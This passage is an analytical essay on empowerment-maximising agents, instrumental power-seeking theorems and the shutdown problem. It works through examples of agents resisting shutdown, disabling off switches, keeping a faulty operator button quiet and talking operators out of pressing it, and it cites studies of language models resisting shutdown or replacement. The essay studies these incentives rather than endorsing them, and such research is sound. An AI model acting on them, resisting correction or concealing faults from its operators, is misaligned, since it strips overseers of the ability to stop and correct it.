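After a death, the program puts the agent back at a starting position. If the forward model learns from a continuous record of what the agent sensed, it may learn that death leads to the start. In that model, death is not an absorbing state, so the proof that it has zero empowerment doesn't apply.

Suppose that stepping into the pit in cell 0 of the seven-cell corridor immediately returns the agent to cell 3, and that the model includes this. Cell 3 still has a two-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, while cells 1 and 2 each have 2.00 bits. A greedy agent in cell 1 therefore steps into the pit, because that is the quickest way to cell 3. With a true pit, the same agent walked away from the edge.

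The value target can contain the same error. If the program bootstraps across the reset, the agent counts the value of its next life as a benefit of dying. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting state worth 30, dying seems to be worth 27, so the agent would choose to die whenever continuing is worth less than that.

Resetting an agent to a random place can preserve its aversion to death, even when the model continues past the reset. Suppose an agent on a ring of 100 cells is certain to die on its next step, with four moves left in its horizon after that. If it always restarts in the same cell, it can end in any of nine cells and has 3.17 bits of empowerment. If it restarts in a random cell, it's equally likely to end up anywhere on the ring whatever moves it has planned, so it has zero empowerment.

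This matters for the hazard worlds of Mohamed and Rezende, an early example of agents acting on learned estimates of empowerment. Their agents worked from images in most of the experiments, used a five-step horizon and followed the greedy rule. In one world, lava spread from the bottom of a maze and eventually filled it. The agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor, which was the only way to protect itself. In another, an agent in a single corridor used bricks to hold back the lava. In a third, which simulated two rolling spheres, a predator chased the agent. The agent learned to escape because its empowerment was highest away from the predator.

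None of these hazards ended the agent's life permanently. Lava reset the agent, and being caught moved it to a random location. The agent had reasons to avoid both even without any concept of a permanent end, because spreading lava left it fewer places to go and random relocation disrupted its control. The evidence is also limited to example runs, with no survival rates or comparison with an agent penalized for being caught.

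Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against exact values in small worlds without hazards. In a world with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 but the $R^2$, another measure of fit, was only 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the cells correctly but were somewhat off in level or scale. They point out that a greedy agent needs only the ranking, but an agent that sums its estimates over an episode that can end also needs the level to be right, because the program compares the sum with zero, the value of ending the episode.

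More recent systems can keep resets out of the calculation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes two agents, DreamerV3 and TWISTER, that learn a model of the world and train on imagined episodes. One component of such a model can predict whether the episode will continue. A designer could use that prediction to stop each imagined action sequence where the episode would end, and assign the same blank reading to every sequence stopped this way. In the corridor, this would restore the original scores, and the agent in cell 1 would again walk away from the pit.

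## Built-in, instrumental and self-grounded survival compared

An agent can avoid death without maximising empowerment. A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels has a reason to stay in working order, because it can't deliver them if it breaks. This is instrumental self-preservation, where survival is useful for some other goal. An empowerment maximiser's aversion to death is built in, since it follows from the objective regardless of the task. Some researchers also claim that empowerment could ground a machine's survival in its own existence, as in living things. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

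### Survival as a means to a goal

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally that capable agents with a wide range of goals would try to keep operating. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and each state carries a reward. They kept the states and possible moves fixed and asked what an optimal agent would do under most possible assignments of rewards.

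In this model, shutdown is a state that the agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. The state can carry any reward, and the agent collects that reward forever. Training programs usually set the value after the end of an episode to zero instead.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk along a hallway to one of three rooms and stay there. It can't stay at its starting point or in the hallway, or return to either. It maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, so only the reward of its final state matters. It therefore shuts down only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than all three rooms. Across all the ways to assign six different rewards to the six states, shutdown is the best choice in a quarter. With 999 rooms instead of three, the fraction falls to one in a thousand.

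The general proof starts with any assignment of rewards under which shutdown is best. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the rooms makes that room best instead. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on. The argument works whenever there is at least one other state in which the agent could remain.

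Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost is about to catch the player from the left. Going left leads to a "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of configurations where the player could stay. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but haven't proved it. The shutdown result also assumes an agent that cares only about the long run. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare the shutdown state with the hallway, and each would have the higher reward in half of the assignments.

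The claim about "most reward functions" counts every assignment of rewards to states equally, but designers don't pick rewards at random. Suppose a designer penalises the agent for taking time, with a reward of −1 in every state except shutdown, which has 0. The optimal agent shuts down at once. The 0 could go in any of six states. Placing it in shutdown favours shutdown, placing it in one of the three rooms favours that room, and placing it in the hallway or the starting point makes no difference in the long run. The theorem is correct about these six assignments, but the designer's ordinary wish to penalise delay led to the one that favours shutdown.

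Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power that resembles empowerment. The power of a state $s$ is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of acting optimally from $s$ when the rewards are $R$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$. The formula subtracts the reward of $s$ itself because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

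If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move freely between the three rooms, each room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. One-step empowerment is 0 bits at shutdown and 1.58 bits in each room. Both measures rank shutdown lowest here, but the ranking by power depends on the rewards. Power at shutdown is the expected reward there, so if the only reward is 1 for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Empowerment at shutdown is zero whatever the rewards are, because its definition doesn't include them.

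Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure and give cases in which empowerment measures control poorly. In one, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. A simple example is an agent that must alternate between a hall and either of two side rooms. From the hall, it has 1 bit of one-step empowerment, but after two steps it is always back in the hall, so its two-step empowerment is zero, the same as if it were dead.

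Another of their cases concerns choices along the way. Suppose two buildings each have two corridors and two rooms. In the first, each corridor leads to a different room, and in the second, each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment over two steps is 1 bit in either building because it counts only the final readings, but only the second building lets the agent choose its corridor and room independently. Turner and colleagues suggest that counting whole paths instead of final states could fix this. An absorbing state would still score zero, since it allows only one path.

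### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

The theorem is part of a larger argument that artificial agents with many different goals would take power from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports this conclusion. He separates three claims, each much stronger than the one before: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that people permanently lose control. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

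His main objection is that the theorem concerns shutdown, while the argument requires a result about disempowerment. An agent's resistance to being switched off helps explain why people couldn't easily stop it if it were already trying to take over, but gives no reason to think it would try. To connect shutdown to disempowerment, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

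Thorstad considers two ways to support the conjecture. The first is that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible. Against this, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that agents seek power by definition, since power here means the ability to achieve goals. But an agent could want that ability to save whales, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

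The objection is right about what the theorem establishes. In the three-room example, the agent avoids shutdown by walking down a hallway, and no other agent loses anything. The model doesn't specify who controls the switch or what the agent can do about it, so it can't show whether the agent would have to overpower someone. But the smaller conclusion still holds under Thorstad's distinction, and an operator who can't switch off a faulty machine has a problem even if the machine isn't seeking power over anyone.

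Likewise, an empowerment-seeking agent that avoids states in which it controls nothing need not seek control over people. However, people are part of its surroundings, and influence over them can add to its options.

Thorstad also argues that the threat would be easy to remove if the counting were sound. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the alternative is the three rooms, the best final state is in Dreamland in three quarters of the assignments. So either designers can lure most agents into Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see its states as much alike and treat them like shutdown. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but points out that it gives up the counting the theorem relies on.

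An empowerment maximiser has no such way out, because its objective doesn't value counting one sheep over counting another. If its sensors distinguish the nine states and it can reach any of them in one step, Dreamland gives it 3.17 bits of empowerment and the rooms only 1.58, so it enters Dreamland and stays. If all nine states produce the same sensor reading, Dreamland gives it zero bits and it stays out. It therefore avoids losing perceptible control, but not a permanent end to useful work.

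Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own goals, so a fact about reassigned rewards has no influence on its conduct. Most rearrangements of those goals would favour survival, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. A person with those two values reversed is possible, but he doesn't think mere luck kept him from becoming that person. Likewise, he expects that a capable agent with reasonable training would come to prefer its own shutdown to the disempowerment of humanity.

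That expectation is a prediction about training, and Thorstad offers no model of training to support it. Turner and colleagues agree that designers try to choose good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't favour harmful power-seeking. Counting reward functions can't settle this disagreement.

An empowerment maximiser's objective is known, so nobody needs to consider how many other objectives would give the same result. But the empowerment result applies only to agents that maximise empowerment or something close to it, while the theorem applies to agents that nobody designed to survive. The empowerment result also depends on the agent's sensors, horizon and forward model, as the earlier calculations showed.

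### Observations that tell the two apart

An agent that avoids a pit while working on a task could be doing so for either reason. The two explanations predict different behaviour once survival no longer serves the task. The following tests are thought experiments using the parcel robot and an empowerment maximiser in the same body.

| Situation | Robot that cares only about the parcel | Empowerment maximiser |
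|---|---|---|
| The parcel has arrived and no other work will come | Indifferent to shutdown | Avoids shutdown |
| It never had a task | Indifferent to shutdown | Avoids shutdown |
| A better robot will deliver the parcel | Hands over | Avoids shutdown |
| Delivery will destroy the robot | Delivers | Refuses |

If the robot earns a reward of 1 for the delivery and nothing afterwards, staying on and shutting down are both worth zero once it has delivered the parcel. Any penalty for running would then make it prefer to shut down. The empowerment maximiser has as many options after the delivery as it would have had without a parcel, so it has the same reason as before to stay on.

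The test requires the task to be over from the agent's point of view. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the parcel arrived may want to go back and check, because checking could be worth up to 0.01 to it. It would then resist shutdown slightly for the sake of the task. Some tasks, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, never end. A robot that expects another parcel tomorrow also has an instrumental reason to be in working order tonight.

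A reward-driven agent with no task assigns every action the same value, so it has no reason to prefer living. The agents that escaped lava in the block world had no task, so their escape is evidence of a built-in aversion to death. Avoiding danger is weaker evidence in an agent that has already learned from tasks, because it may be a habit. For example, a robot that learned to avoid stairs while carrying parcels may keep avoiding them when it has nothing to carry.

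The result of the successor test depends on the robot's exact goal. Suppose the robot has a 90 per cent chance of delivering the parcel and its successor has a 95 per cent chance. The robot will hand over the job if its goal is for the parcel to arrive, but not if its goal is to deliver the parcel itself. Many reinforcement learners have the second kind of goal, because their reward stops when their own episode ends. Refusing to hand over the job therefore doesn't prove that an agent values empowerment. Handing it over willingly is better evidence that an agent doesn't value empowerment, since the successor's options add nothing to the channel capacity from the agent's own actions to its own sensors.

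*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) found that many language models favoured themselves over a better replacement. The paper takes this as a sign of instrumental self-preservation, but an agent that cared only about the work would have accepted the replacement.

The two motives differ most clearly when completing the task destroys the agent. Suppose a space probe can take its most valuable measurement only by crashing into a planet. It should crash if its only goal is that measurement, whereas an empowerment maximiser would stay in orbit.

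Real agents may combine the motives, as in experiments where Leibfried and colleagues added an empowerment reward to a task reward. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, empowerment is 2 bits per step with a weight of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Empowerment then adds 0.2 per step, which makes the rest of the agent's life worth 2 to it, apart from the task. Handing over to the better robot raises the expected value of the delivery by only 0.5, so the agent refuses, even though the delivery is worth 50 times as much to it as one step of empowerment. An observer who saw only the refusal couldn't tell how much each motive contributed. Repeating the test with successors of different quality would help separate them, because the robot that cares only about the parcel hands over as soon as the successor is better than itself, whereas this agent needs an improvement of more than 20 percentage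 points in the chance of delivery.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language models that didn't comply with shutdown requests cited unfinished work. That explanation fits the instrumental reading and is not evidence of an empowerment drive.

### The enactive argument

These tests can show that an agent avoids death even when it has no task, but not that its survival matters to it. The idea that survival matters to an agent comes from enactive cognitive science. In this theory, the world already has significance for a living thing, because some things help it stay alive and others threaten it. It doesn't first build a picture of a ready-made world and then look for what is important in it.

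In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this into design principles for artificial agents. They objected that in ordinary robotics the designer decides what counts as good or bad for the robot, so the robot's actions have a purpose only from the designer's point of view. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment can supply the value function such a robot lacks. Their argument has five steps.

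1. An agent acts for purposes of its own only if its values come from its own nature and not from outside.
2. Living things have such values because their existence is precarious. A stone persists without doing anything, but an organism is a network of processes that must constantly keep one another going, or it falls apart. An artificial agent would need the same kind of self-maintaining organisation, which Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy. It would also need adaptivity, the ability to notice that it is drifting towards its own breakdown and to turn back in time.
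3. Maintaining a precarious existence takes energy and materials, and the agent can get them only by acting on the world and sensing the results. Empowerment measures its capacity to do so. When that capacity reaches zero, the agent can no longer recover without outside help, so zero marks the boundary of its viability.
4. Keeping empowerment above zero means keeping the ability to keep it above zero. The process therefore maintains itself, as an organism does.
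5. Higher and lower values of empowerment tell the agent whether it is moving away from the boundary or towards it. Maximising empowerment therefore provides adaptivity without any additional mechanism.

Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that when an agent with a precarious existence evaluates its surroundings by empowerment, the relevance it finds there is genuinely its own. They count deactivating a robot as a kind of death because the robot cannot regain control by itself, even though someone could turn it on again. They add that energy is a worse indicator than empowerment, since a robot can be off with a full battery.

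The third step is too strong for empowerment as researchers usually calculate it. The agent falling into a net can have zero empowerment and still recover unaided, while the program in the doomed aircraft can have 3 bits. Zero empowerment is equivalent to having no chance of recovery only if the horizon is long enough and all deaths look the same to the agent.

The fifth step has a similar weakness, because the agent in the corridor gained empowerment by moving from the far wall towards the pit, which was the boundary of its viability. Guckelsberger and Salge cite the study of three agents sharing food as evidence that empowerment maximisers can maintain a precarious existence when energy is scarce, but some of those agents were indifferent between eating and dying.

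### Whose objective it is

Even if every step in the argument about empowerment were sound, somebody still had to program the objective. In the block world, a researcher wrote the rule for choosing actions and the rule that lava is fatal. Changing one line would have made the lava harmless, and the agent would then have treated it like the rest of the landscape. This looks very much like the arrangement Froese and Ziemke criticised, except that the designer's values take a more general form.

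Guckelsberger and Salge concede part of this. They write that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself make an agent's existence precarious, and that the designer must supply the danger or let it arise from the agent's dependence on its environment. They also accept that empowerment isn't truly emergent when a designer builds it into the agent, but they consider it intrinsic enough because it is local and has the same form for every body.

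That reply shows that the objective is general, not that it belongs to the agent. A designer could also give every robot the objective of minimising the number of different sensor readings it receives. This objective would be just as local and independent of the body, yet would lead many robots to switch themselves off.

The enactive view doesn't depend on where a drive came from, so it can accept that organisms didn't choose their values and that evolution gave them the drive to survive. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) explains autonomy by how a system works now. In an autonomous system, each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other, and the whole breaks down if they stop supporting each other. Values arise from this organisation because events help or harm it, without an observer having to decide which events are good.

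By that standard, the agent in the block world isn't autonomous. When lava touches it, its moves stop working, but the program that calculates its empowerment runs on undamaged. Nothing the agent does keeps that program going, and its "death" is one more state in a simulation that somebody else maintains. A robot would come closer to autonomy if it had to find electricity to run the computer that guides its search. Even so, its motors and frame would last for years on a shelf. Guckelsberger and Salge point out that switching off a present-day robot usually does little harm, because the robot doesn't constantly have to repair itself.

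Guckelsberger and Salge also make a stricter proposal, which answers the worry better. The designer would set up an environment in which self-maintaining systems could form, using empowerment only as a guide to the conditions they would need, and wouldn't give the agent an objective. If such a system emerged and behaved as if it were maximising empowerment, nobody would have programmed it to. They don't report any attempt to build such a system, and they write that there is not yet a way to test whether a non-biological system maintains itself as a distinct unit.

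Even if a system behaves as if it were maximising empowerment, that would not be enough to show that anything matters to it. The formula for empowerment might fit its behaviour equally well if nothing did. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that free-energy minimisation, the principle behind active inference, can describe two pendulums hanging from the same beam. As their swings synchronise, one can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion, but neither has a point of view.

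Kiverstein and colleagues think it would be very difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves, as cells do, so they favour robots that acquire habits. A habit sustains itself because the nerves, muscles and surroundings it depends on stay organised only if the agent keeps performing it. An agent could then judge situations by whether they support its habits, and those norms would come from its own history. But a habit such as smoking, one of their examples, can sustain itself at the expense of the body, so an agent could have values of its own and still care little about survival. Conversely, an empowerment maximiser can reliably avoid death even though every value it acts on comes from its designer.

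### From self-preservation to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues give two arguments that mortality might also make machines care about others, but they do not test either in experiments of their own.

One way an agent can come to protect others is through their usefulness to it. Other agents can expand or limit the futures it can reach, and agents that cooperate can often reach more futures than any of them could alone, because they pool resources and information. An agent that looks far enough ahead should therefore protect the partners its own options depend on.

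The resulting care is instrumental and lasts only as long as the partner is useful. Suppose an agent has 4 bits of empowerment when it works alone and 5 bits with a partner's help. It has a reason to keep the partner safe. But by the earlier calculation, it would be better off alone if the partner's clumsiness created more than a 20 per cent chance of a fatal accident. It would also replace a reliable partner with a machine that gave the same help and needed less attention.

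The other way is for the agent to count others as part of itself. An embodied agent doesn't control its own body perfectly, and it may predict a dependable partner almost as well as its own arm. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent without a fixed line between itself and the world could come to include such partners in its model of itself. Protecting them would then be a form of self-preservation. This care would be less conditional than care based on usefulness, but it would favour partners who are predictable and well coordinated with the agent. A stranger or a confused patient might not be included, although Christov-Moore and colleagues have settings such as eldercare in mind.

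The most relevant evidence Christov-Moore and colleagues cite comes from simulations in which two agents each had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. Agents helped their partner only when their own drive included the partner's condition, and being able to observe that condition was not enough. They present this as support for extending the boundaries of the self. The result also counts against the idea that care emerges from mortality alone, because all the agents were mortal but only those with the extra term in their drive showed care.

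The second example is an agent that has a pet and follows the maximum occupancy principle. The agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move about more, though it had no explicit goal of helping. This happened when the pet's states were part of the agent's representation of the world, so that the pet's movements added to the variety the agent was maximising. An empowerment maximiser would have less reason to free the pet, since it gains nothing from movements it can't influence.

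Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that mortal agents would be cautious about irreversible actions, because such actions can close off futures. An empowerment maximiser would be cautious only about closing off its own futures. It would avoid breaking a tool it needs, but it has no reason to spare someone else's tool unless the loss would eventually limit its own options. It will also take an irreversible step that gives it more options, like the agent that chose the larger hall although the door locked behind it.

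They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. They present no evidence for either claim. The second is doubtful for an agent that maximises only its own empowerment, because the priority it most clearly shares with people is staying alive.

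## When an empowerment-seeking agent would resist being switched off

An agent can have a lot to lose from shutdown and still do nothing to prevent it. The conclusion that an empowerment maximiser would resist depends on five premises:

1. Once the agent is off, none of its possible actions affects its sensors within its horizon.
2. Its forward model includes the switch and predicts this loss.
3. It expects a press soon enough, and with a high enough probability, to change its scores.
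4. At least one of its actions makes a press less likely.
5. That action doesn't cost the agent more than it gains.

If all five hold, the agent takes the action because it leads to a state with a higher score. Resistance here means anything that makes shutdown less likely, from keeping away from the operator to disabling the switch. The agent can resist without fearing death or being hostile towards the operator.

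### Shutdowns and pauses

A stop removes all the agent's options only if it lasts at least as long as the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent on an open line of cells can move left, stay or move right, and looks ten steps ahead. It can end in 21 cells, so its empowerment is 4.39 bits. If it is about to be paused for four steps, it has six moves left and can end in 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits. If it is about to be shut down, it can end only in its current cell, so its empowerment is zero.

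| Horizon | No stop | Four-step pause | Ten-step pause | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 4.39 bits | 3.70 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 7.65 bits | 7.59 bits | 7.50 bits | 0 |

A longer horizon gives the agent less reason to avoid pauses and more reason to avoid permanent shutdown. With a very short horizon, the agent can't tell the two apart. For example, a greedy robot that looks two seconds ahead has as much reason to avoid a five-second pause as to avoid permanent shutdown.

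These figures assume that the pause starts at once and that nobody moves the agent during the pause. If the agent doesn't know whether the pause will come, it can plan to stay put for four steps and then use the other six. Its ten-step empowerment is therefore at least 3.70 bits.

The difference between a pause and a shutdown is much larger for an agent that sums empowerment over time. Such an agent loses about 1.6 bits in total from the four-step pause, because its score climbs back to 4.39 as the pause runs out. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 439 bits from a shutdown.

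A shutdown may also be incomplete. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that when many AI agents work together, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. If we treat the whole group as a single agent, pressing the off switch then removes only some of its options.

### What the agent expects

A robot records nothing while it is off, so it may never learn what the switch does. If someone turns it off every evening and on again every morning, its record jumps from evening to morning. It learns that pressing the switch leads to the next morning, much as an agent can learn from resets that death leads back to the start. The robot then has no reason to avoid the switch, even when the shutdown will be permanent.

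An agent whose model does include the switch also has to predict what the person who might press it will do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game whose human partner could kill it with an arrow. The companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so it always avoided the player's line of fire, whatever the player intended. A more trusting model of the player reduced this avoidance.

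To resist being switched off, the agent also has to expect the button press within its horizon. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and plans 15 steps ahead looks only 1.5 seconds ahead. If its operator plans to turn it off at six o'clock, its scores don't change until just before six, when the operator may already have a finger on the button. An agent with a short enough horizon can therefore be strongly averse to shutdown but have no time to resist it.

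### A robot that turns off near people

Salge and Polani simulated a robot in a room with obstacles and a person. For safety, the robot turns off whenever it is within a fixed distance of the person. They used 2,000 random paths to predict where the person might go in the next three steps, and calculated the robot's empowerment at each position in the room. Empowerment was zero within the stop distance. It was also lower just outside, because the person might walk up to the robot and because the person's unpredictable movements make the results of the robot's own actions less certain.

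The two versions differed only in how the robot assumed the person would move. In the more accurate version, the robot expected the person to head for the upper left. This shifted the area of low empowerment in that direction and sharpened the contrast between good and bad positions. The robot could then keep more empowerment close to the person by staying on the side the person was leaving.

An agent's empowerment can depend heavily on what it predicts a nearby person will do. Suppose a slow robot has 2 bits of one-step empowerment if it stays on, and the person beside it is equally likely to step in any of four directions, one of which would turn the robot off whatever it did. If the robot can't tell which way the person will step, its empowerment is 1.5 bits. If it knows that the person will step away, it has the full 2 bits, and if it knows that the person will step towards it, it has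 none.

The simulation supports the claim that a robot with such a stop would tend to keep away from people. The robot could only move, so the simulation doesn't show whether it would try to disable the stop if it could. Salge and Polani also infer the robot's behaviour from a map of scores. The map simplifies an earlier experiment in which a physical robot followed a person while trying to keep its empowerment high. That robot kept away from walls and tight passages, but its model left out the person's behaviour, so the experiment didn't test whether it would avoid people.

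The robot's sensor in the simulation reports only its position, so being switched off in two different places counts as two outcomes. When the robot is just outside the stop distance, some of its empowerment may therefore come from being able to reach places where it would be off, as with the doomed aircraft that could choose its crash site. If the sensor gave a blank reading whenever the robot was off, this effect would disappear and the robot would probably keep further away.

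People can also attract an empowerment maximiser. Salge and Polani note that someone who repairs or recharges a robot could give it a reason to approach, if the benefit comes within its horizon. Without such a benefit, they expect the robot to drift away. In the same simulation, they also consider an objective based on the person's influence over the robot, which would keep it nearby.

Salge and Polani criticise crude kill switches. Stopping every motor at once can damage the robot or harm a person who depends on it, such as a patient it is helping down the stairs, and sometimes safety requires the robot to act. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring that a stop button or similar procedure bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may stop a system or what counts as a safe state. These are good reasons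 to design stops carefully, but an empowerment maximiser has the same reason to avoid even a well-designed stop if it removes all the robot's options.

### Actions that affect the switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a simple program is easy to stop with a button. Stopping an agent becomes difficult when it can consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building new agents that have no button. A robot arm bolted to a bench, with its switch in another room, may have no action that makes a press less likely, in which case it can't resist, however much empowerment it would lose. But a program that only produces text may be able to talk its operator out of pressing the button.

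For a greedy agent to reach the switch, its score must also rise with each step along the way. If the switch is 20 steps away and the agent looks only 15 steps ahead, none of the action sequences it considers reaches the switch, so it has no reason to set off. Closer to the switch, each step may raise the agent's score because it will soon be able to end the danger, just as each step of building the bridge raised the block-world agent's score.

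*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press (making one less likely), or try to press it (making a press more likely). Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. The proof relies on six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

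An empowerment maximiser fits that assumption because it scores the states it reaches regardless of how it reached them. Thornley also assumes that the agent plans by working backwards from later choices. A greedy empowerment maximiser doesn't do this, but it still favours avoiding shutdown when two actions lead to equally good running states, because the action with the lower chance of shutdown has the higher average score.

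Thorstad replies to Thornley by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. This is a fair point about agents in general, but an empowerment maximiser has no such conditional preference. A request changes its behaviour only by changing what the agent expects to be able to do next.

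### How much the agent would give up

Salge and Polani don't calculate how strong the incentive to resist would be, but it can be worked out for a simple case. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

Suppose an agent would have 6 bits of empowerment over 15 steps, equivalent to 64 equally distinct outcomes, if nobody could turn it off. Each step has an independent 2 per cent chance that someone turns it off for good. Once off, it always gets the same blank reading, which it never gets while running. It can change this risk only by disabling the switch, which takes one action.

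The chance that the agent is still running after 15 steps is $0.98^{15}$, or 0.74. The erasure-channel formula gives it an empowerment of 0.74 × 6, or about 4.4 bits. Disabling the switch would restore the other 1.6 bits. The chance that it is still running after 100 steps is only 0.13.

| Agent | Score with the switch | Score without it | Fewest outcomes it would accept to be rid of the switch |
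|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 15-step horizon | 4.4 | 6 | 22 of 64 |
| Greedy, 100-step horizon | 0.8 | 6 | 2 of 64 |
| Sums 15-step empowerment, discount factor 0.99 | 149 | 600 | 3 of 64 |

For comparison, the table assumes that the agent with the longer horizon also has 6 bits of empowerment when the switch is disabled. The agent that sums its empowerment loses more than the greedy agent with the same horizon, because the risk lowers each score and makes the agent less likely to collect later ones.

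In the greedy 15-step case, the agent would disable the switch even if doing so destroyed almost two thirds of its options. But the incentive shrinks quickly as presses become rarer. If the chance of a press is one in 10,000 per step, the 15-step agent loses only about 0.009 bits of empowerment, far less than the differences that sampling error could produce in the block world. An agent that calculated empowerment exactly would still disable the switch if doing so didn't reduce its options, because the greedy rule picks the highest score, however small the margin.

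At the other extreme, the agent may be certain that someone will turn it off within its horizon whatever it does. Every action then scores zero, so it has no reason to resist. The incentive to resist depends on how much an action can reduce the chance of shutdown, not on how high that chance is.

Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent prefers an action that makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, even at some loss to itself, if the reward for shutting down is low enough. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers may press the button, and the agent acts again. The agent has its ordinary objective if nobody presses the button, and receives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

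For an empowerment maximiser, the reward after a press is zero. Suppose it has empowerment $E$ and a probability $s$ of still running at the end of its horizon. An action that changes these to $E'$ and $s'$ is worthwhile if

$$s'E' > sE$$

In the example, an agent that could raise its chance of running from 74 to 90 per cent would do so as long as it kept more than 4.9 of its 6 bits.

An agent with goals besides empowerment may decide differently. Thorstad points out that self-preservation can help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for people's preferences. In the table, the agent that sums its empowerment loses 451 bits because of the switch. If empowerment has a weight of 0.1 in its objective, the agent would let the operator keep the switch only if doing so gave it more than about 45 units of reward. A designer would need to know the agent's horizon, discount factor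 and expected risk to tell whether another goal would outweigh the loss.

### A switch the agent can press itself

The agent may also be able to turn itself off. As with the jump from the cliff, having this option can raise its empowerment, but the agent doesn't use it.

On the open line with a ten-step horizon, the effect depends on who can press the switch. Suppose again that a person with access to the switch has a 2 per cent chance of pressing it at each step.

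| Who can press the switch | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Only the agent | 4.46 |
| Nobody | 4.39 |
| The agent and the person | 3.59 |
| Only the person | 3.59 |

The agent has the most empowerment when only it can press the switch. Its own access adds less than 0.1 bits if the person has no access. If the person has access too, the agent's access adds nothing, because the person's presses already produce the blank reading about 18 per cent of the time, and that reading would reveal too little about what the agent had chosen. The person's access reduces the agent's empowerment by about 0.8 bits, so the agent would give up its own access to remove the person's. If only the agent can reach an off switch, it may keep the switch working to preserve its own options, which isn't evidence that it would let anyone else use it.

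This also gives the agent no reason to report a fault that disables the operator's button. If the button worked only for the operator, the fault would raise the agent's empowerment from 3.59 to 4.39 bits.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without a model of the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. These interruptions make outdoor work seem less rewarding than it is, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors.

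Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in the world, so that the agent seems to have chosen to stop. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, update the value of an action towards different targets:

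$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its values using the best action available in the next state, even if the agent was forced to take a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, so interruptions reduce its values. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action it would have chosen without the interruption.

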